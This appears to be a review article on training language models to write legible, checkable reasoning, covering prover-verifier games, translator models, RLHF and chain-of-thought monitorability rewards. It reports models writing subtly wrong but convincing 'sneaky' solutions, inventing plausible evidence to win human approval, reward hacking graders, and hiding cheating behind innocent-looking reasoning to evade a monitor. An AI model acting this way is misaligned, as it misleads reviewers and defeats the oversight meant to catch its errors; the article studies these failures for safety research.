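Developers often enforce a minimum by raising the weight whenever the score falls below it, but this doesn't guarantee that every output will comply. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues point out in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) that a training penalty only encourages a model to be interpretable, whereas building the requirement into the model's design can guarantee it. Their interpretable language models performed as well as equivalent opaque ones, and they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability results from how people design models. But their guarantee covers properties such as which concepts a prediction depends on. No known design ensures that a doctor will notice a wrong dose, so the legibility of written text still depends on training and testing.

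### Training against a weaker checker

Most work on training language models to be legible starts from the prover-verifier experiment that Kirchner and colleagues published in 2024. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. The models were from the GPT-4 family and are far behind today's. Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed games of this kind in 2021.

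In the ideal case, the verifier's score is either 0 or 1 and two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier gives it 1.
- **Soundness:** if any prover of the same kind writes an incorrect solution, the verifier gives it 0.

Without soundness, a verifier could accept everything and still satisfy completeness. Neural networks cannot meet either condition perfectly, so the researchers looked for a verifier that accepted most correct solutions and was hard for provers to fool.

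Testing soundness requires somebody to try to fool the verifier, so the prover plays two roles. A prompt tells it either to be helpful or to be "sneaky", which means writing a wrong solution with a subtle flaw. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The researchers train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. They train a new prover by reinforcement learning and assign it one of the two roles at random for each problem.
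3. They add the prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

Only the collection of solutions carries over between rounds. Each new verifier learns from the tricks that fooled the last one, so the sneaky prover has to find new tricks.

The reward depends on both the verifier's score and the prover's role. For each batch of solutions to a problem, the researchers subtract the batch's average score from each score. A solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution above it earns its adjusted score if it suits the role, and loses that amount if it does not. Here is a made-up batch of four:

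| Solution | Adjusted score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and very convincing | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong and slightly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to put convincing the verifier first, so the helpful prover loses more for a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier than for a wrong one that slightly convinces it. A reward that put correctness first worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could probably tell them apart without looking for mistakes.

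Over the rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became smaller. Early solutions often contained several obvious ones. A later solution, about painting three rooms, was sound except that it divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it called for four gallons of paint when three were enough.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that if provers can write every possible solution, completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game reaches an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first. Real networks may never reach that equilibrium.

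### The legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same kind of prover only to get correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it worked each problem in several ways. Later they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

In the main human study, 75 people had up to 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model, worked for at most four hours and never learned whether their judgements were right. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

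OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from a model trained only for correctness as when checking less optimized ones, and also took longer. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful. The length of the solutions may explain part of this, since it is hard to read three versions of a solution in 45 seconds.

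After prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, but the helpful prover's own accuracy rose only half as much as that of the prover trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two provers' accuracy at about 60% and 80%, so the legibility tax is about 20 points. These figures imply that the starting model was right about 40% of the time.

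Kirchner and colleagues say this figure may be too pessimistic. The prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, and separating the two might reduce the loss of accuracy. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training at a less accurate but more legible point, though they knew of no principled way to choose one.

The method worked with verifiers trained on about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Training became unstable with a verifier a tenth the size of the smallest of these. One prover, asked for a father's age, repeated "this means" many times and answered 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the answers were accurate, but the solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Badly chosen settings may have caused these failures. Kirchner and colleagues also suspect that a tiny verifier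 cannot follow the solutions at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

Some of the evidence comes from an earlier pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. Over a month, ten people judged solutions, starting with those from the early rounds, and had a minute for each. They could have improved with practice or become tired, and either would look like an effect of the model's training. The pilot is the only human evidence that sneaky solutions became harder to catch and that the largest verifier led to illegible solutions. The finding that helpful solutions became easier to judge comes from the main study and is much more reliable.

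### A separate translator

To try to avoid the legibility tax, Kim and Lee first train a solver only to be correct. They then train a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the final answer. A sneaky translator tries to make wrong answers convincing, and the verifier learns from both translators.

They used Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator, a small model even when it came out in 2023, and tested the system on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

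| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translation lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the 2024 method is less informative, because Kim and Lee's version of that method fell 35 points behind the solver, while the original fell about 20 points behind. They acknowledge that their version had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could have lowered its score.

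They did not test the translations on people. They observed that the text generally became shorter and more structured, but nobody knows whether a reader with 45 seconds would catch more mistakes. The method also shifts some of the work to a second model, which has to write out every solution.

A translation doesn't necessarily show how the solver found its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which happened 99.8% of the time. But if the solver guessed correctly or made two mistakes that canceled out, the translator could still write a proper derivation that the solver never used. That derivation is enough for a tax inspector who only needs to know whether the figure is right, but a safety team that wants to know whether the solver guessed also needs the original text. Researchers could test whether translations hide canceling mistakes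 by planting some in the solver's solutions and counting how often readers can find traces of them in the translations.

Wrong answers are a harder problem, because a translator that keeps the answer has to argue for it. The reward includes only a weak penalty for making a wrong answer convincing. A convincing version can lose at most about 1.7, because the translator writes four versions of each solution and a version's normalized score can't exceed that. An unconvincing version loses 2. So even when the solver is wrong, the translator gets a higher reward by being somewhat convincing.

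### Approval without correctness

Another way to train for legibility is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which researchers collect people's ratings of a model's responses, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and train the language model to score well on it. Unlike the prover-verifier game, RLHF doesn't require known answers, but people may give high ratings to responses with mistakes they don't notice.

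Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

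For the reading task, the researchers used one reward that imitated human judgements of such arguments and another that imitated general preferences from a site where people compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which was close to how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Mistaken human judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
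|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at either task, but approval rose in both. In the reading task, it rose because the text looked clearer. The arguments became more consistent, and the models invented more plausible evidence, such as statistics. In the programming task, approval rose because the wrong programs became harder to follow, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. The students relied on their own tests instead of reading the code, and the programs often passed.

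Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the result to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They report that when they corrected one of the experiments, the reward hacking disappeared and accuracy rose above 70%. They do not dispute that human feedback can encourage models to mislead people. The bugs make the original study weak evidence of what ordinary training does. It is still good evidence that people can approve more wrong answers without noticing, because the bugs did not affect how people judged the outputs.

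*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its responses got the top rating, but it also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have seen a large improvement.

Text that is easy to follow may not show readers which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step of a chain of thought mattered by restarting the model 50 times from that point and counting how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model checked for an error twice, in very similar words. The first check changed nothing, while the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

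AI judges that read such text did better than chance at picking out the important steps, but far worse than they could have. A judge trained to do this did fairly well when the model's answer was wrong, but still poorly when it was right. Du and colleagues tested only AI judges, so people might do better. Readers need to know which steps mattered only if they don't have time to check every one.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

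Some researchers think developers should not reward a model's reasoning for looking good, because the model may learn to hide its mistakes or intentions. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward that doesn't require judging how the reasoning looks. The reward depends on mutual information, which here measures how much the chain of thought reveals about the output beyond what the question already does.

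The model writes 16 attempts at a question. For attempt $i$, with question $x$, reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{I}_i = \ln \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model itself gives to the output. Suppose the model gives a certain tax figure a probability of 0.8 after the reasoning that led to it, and 0.05 after each of the other 15 chains of thought. The average is about 0.097, so the estimate is $\ln(0.8/0.097)$, or about 2.1. If the figure were equally likely after all 16, the estimate would be zero. Reasoning can therefore score low because it is vague, or because every attempt leads to the same answer, however clear it is. The researchers also adjust for the length of the output and put a cap on the reward.

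Anwar and colleagues show that reading a model's reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the information that the reasoning carries about some property of the output, such as whether the model cheated. With $I = 0.02$, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. A real monitor may gain less because it can't interpret the reasoning or doesn't recognise cheating.

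They tested the reward on three tasks that a model could cheat on. In the first, a coding task, it could write code that worked only for the two tests it had seen. In the second, a mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as correct. In the third, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, and the grader checked only the syntax, so a meaningless statement could pass. Another model read the first model's reasoning and looked for cheating.

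When the researchers also rewarded the model for getting past this monitor, it learned to cheat while writing reasoning that looked innocent. In the mathematics and Lean tasks, the reasoning became misleading even without that reward. Adding the mutual-information reward removed the cheating in coding, prevented it in mathematics and reduced it in Lean.

An AI judge also scored the final models' reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how much of the necessary reasoning it contained:

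| Training reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and getting past the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Both, plus mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The same judge scored legibility at 3.94 or higher in every case. The coding model trained only on the task got a perfect 4 for legibility but 0.81 for coverage. Its text was easy to follow but left out most of the reasoning, and a developer who measured only legibility would have seen no sign of the omission.

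The reward makes reasoning more informative but not more legible. In the formula, the trained model is also the reader, so reasoning in a private code would score as well as plain English. Anwar and colleagues found that their models generally did not invent such codes, but accept that models could.

They also told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of its chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, while explicit attempts to exploit the grader rose only from 0.1% to 0.9%. The effect on accuracy is unclear. With an ordinary prompt, the model was right 81.6% of the time with the mutual-information reward and 91.4% with the task reward. With prompts that described the grader, its accuracy with the mutual-information reward was 90% or more.

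*Monitorability Is Trainable* turns the idea into a separate stage of training. It concentrates on the least informative chains of thought and limits how far the model can change the output that follows from a given piece of reasoning, which makes a private code harder to develop. The experimenters applied it to a coding model that had learned to hide its cheating:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
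| Attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Attempts that really solved the problem | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Honest attempts that the monitor flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Reasoning grew from about 53 tokens to 237, but length alone does not explain the improvement. With a reward for longer reasoning instead, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. Even with the better method, the monitor missed more than 60% of the remaining cases.

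In another test, the experimenters trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which made it harder to monitor. The new stage then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on graduate-level science questions and gave up about a fifth of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24%. *Monitorability Is Trainable* treats illegible text as a separate problem that this method does not address, and leaves open whether the gains would survive further training.

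### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Reader during training | Price | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Many human ratings | A model of the raters | Collecting the ratings | People approve convincing mistakes |
| Prover and verifier | Known answers | A weaker model | About half the gain in accuracy | People may read differently from the verifier, especially on harder tasks |
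| Solver and translator | Known answers | A weaker model | A second model for every output | The text may hide how the solver found the answer |
| Mutual information | Several attempts at each question | The model itself | Usually longer reasoning | The text may inform the model but not a person |

A tax authority has years of past cases with known figures, so it could use the prover-verifier method or a translator. A hospital has no single correct discharge summary to compare with, but it can still train a verifier by planting a wrong dose in a good summary, because it then knows which version is wrong.

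A developer could also combine the methods, using mutual information to keep the solver's reasoning informative for a safety team and a translator to write the version that inspectors read. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on people.

### A test of lasting legibility

These studies do not show that people can still check a model's work on hard tasks after the model has become much better at them. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reasoning was consistently less monitorable on harder tasks, and that training on very hard ones brought negligible gains. Making a model's work checkable in school mathematics may therefore be weak evidence that people could check its work on a complicated tax case.

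A convincing experiment would use problems whose answers the researchers know but which readers could not solve in the time allowed. Researchers would train five versions of the same model, one for correctness alone and one with each of the four methods. Qualified readers would judge the models' solutions and some written by human experts, in random order and without knowing the source of each. Random order would avoid the main flaw of the 2024 pilot.

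Half of the solutions would be wrong. Some of these would contain the model's ordinary mistakes, and others would come from a sneaky model that none of the verifiers had been trained against. The researchers would report separately how many correct solutions readers accepted and how many of each kind of mistake they caught. They would also compare the versions' accuracy for the same amount of computing, to show how much accuracy each method loses.

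To find out whether legibility lasts, they would then continue training every version for correctness alone and repeat the test twice. With 300 judgements per version at each of three stages, the study would need 4,500 judgements. At ten minutes each, that is 750 hours of expert time, not counting the human-written solutions. The main study in 2024 needed at most 200 hours, from people without special training.

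A method would pass if readers did about as well with its solutions as with the human-written ones, including at the last stage. If they caught the ordinary mistakes but missed the sneaky ones, the text would be less legible than it looked. If they did well at first but worse after the model was trained further, the developer would have to keep legibility in the objective, and accept its drawbacks, for as long as training continued.
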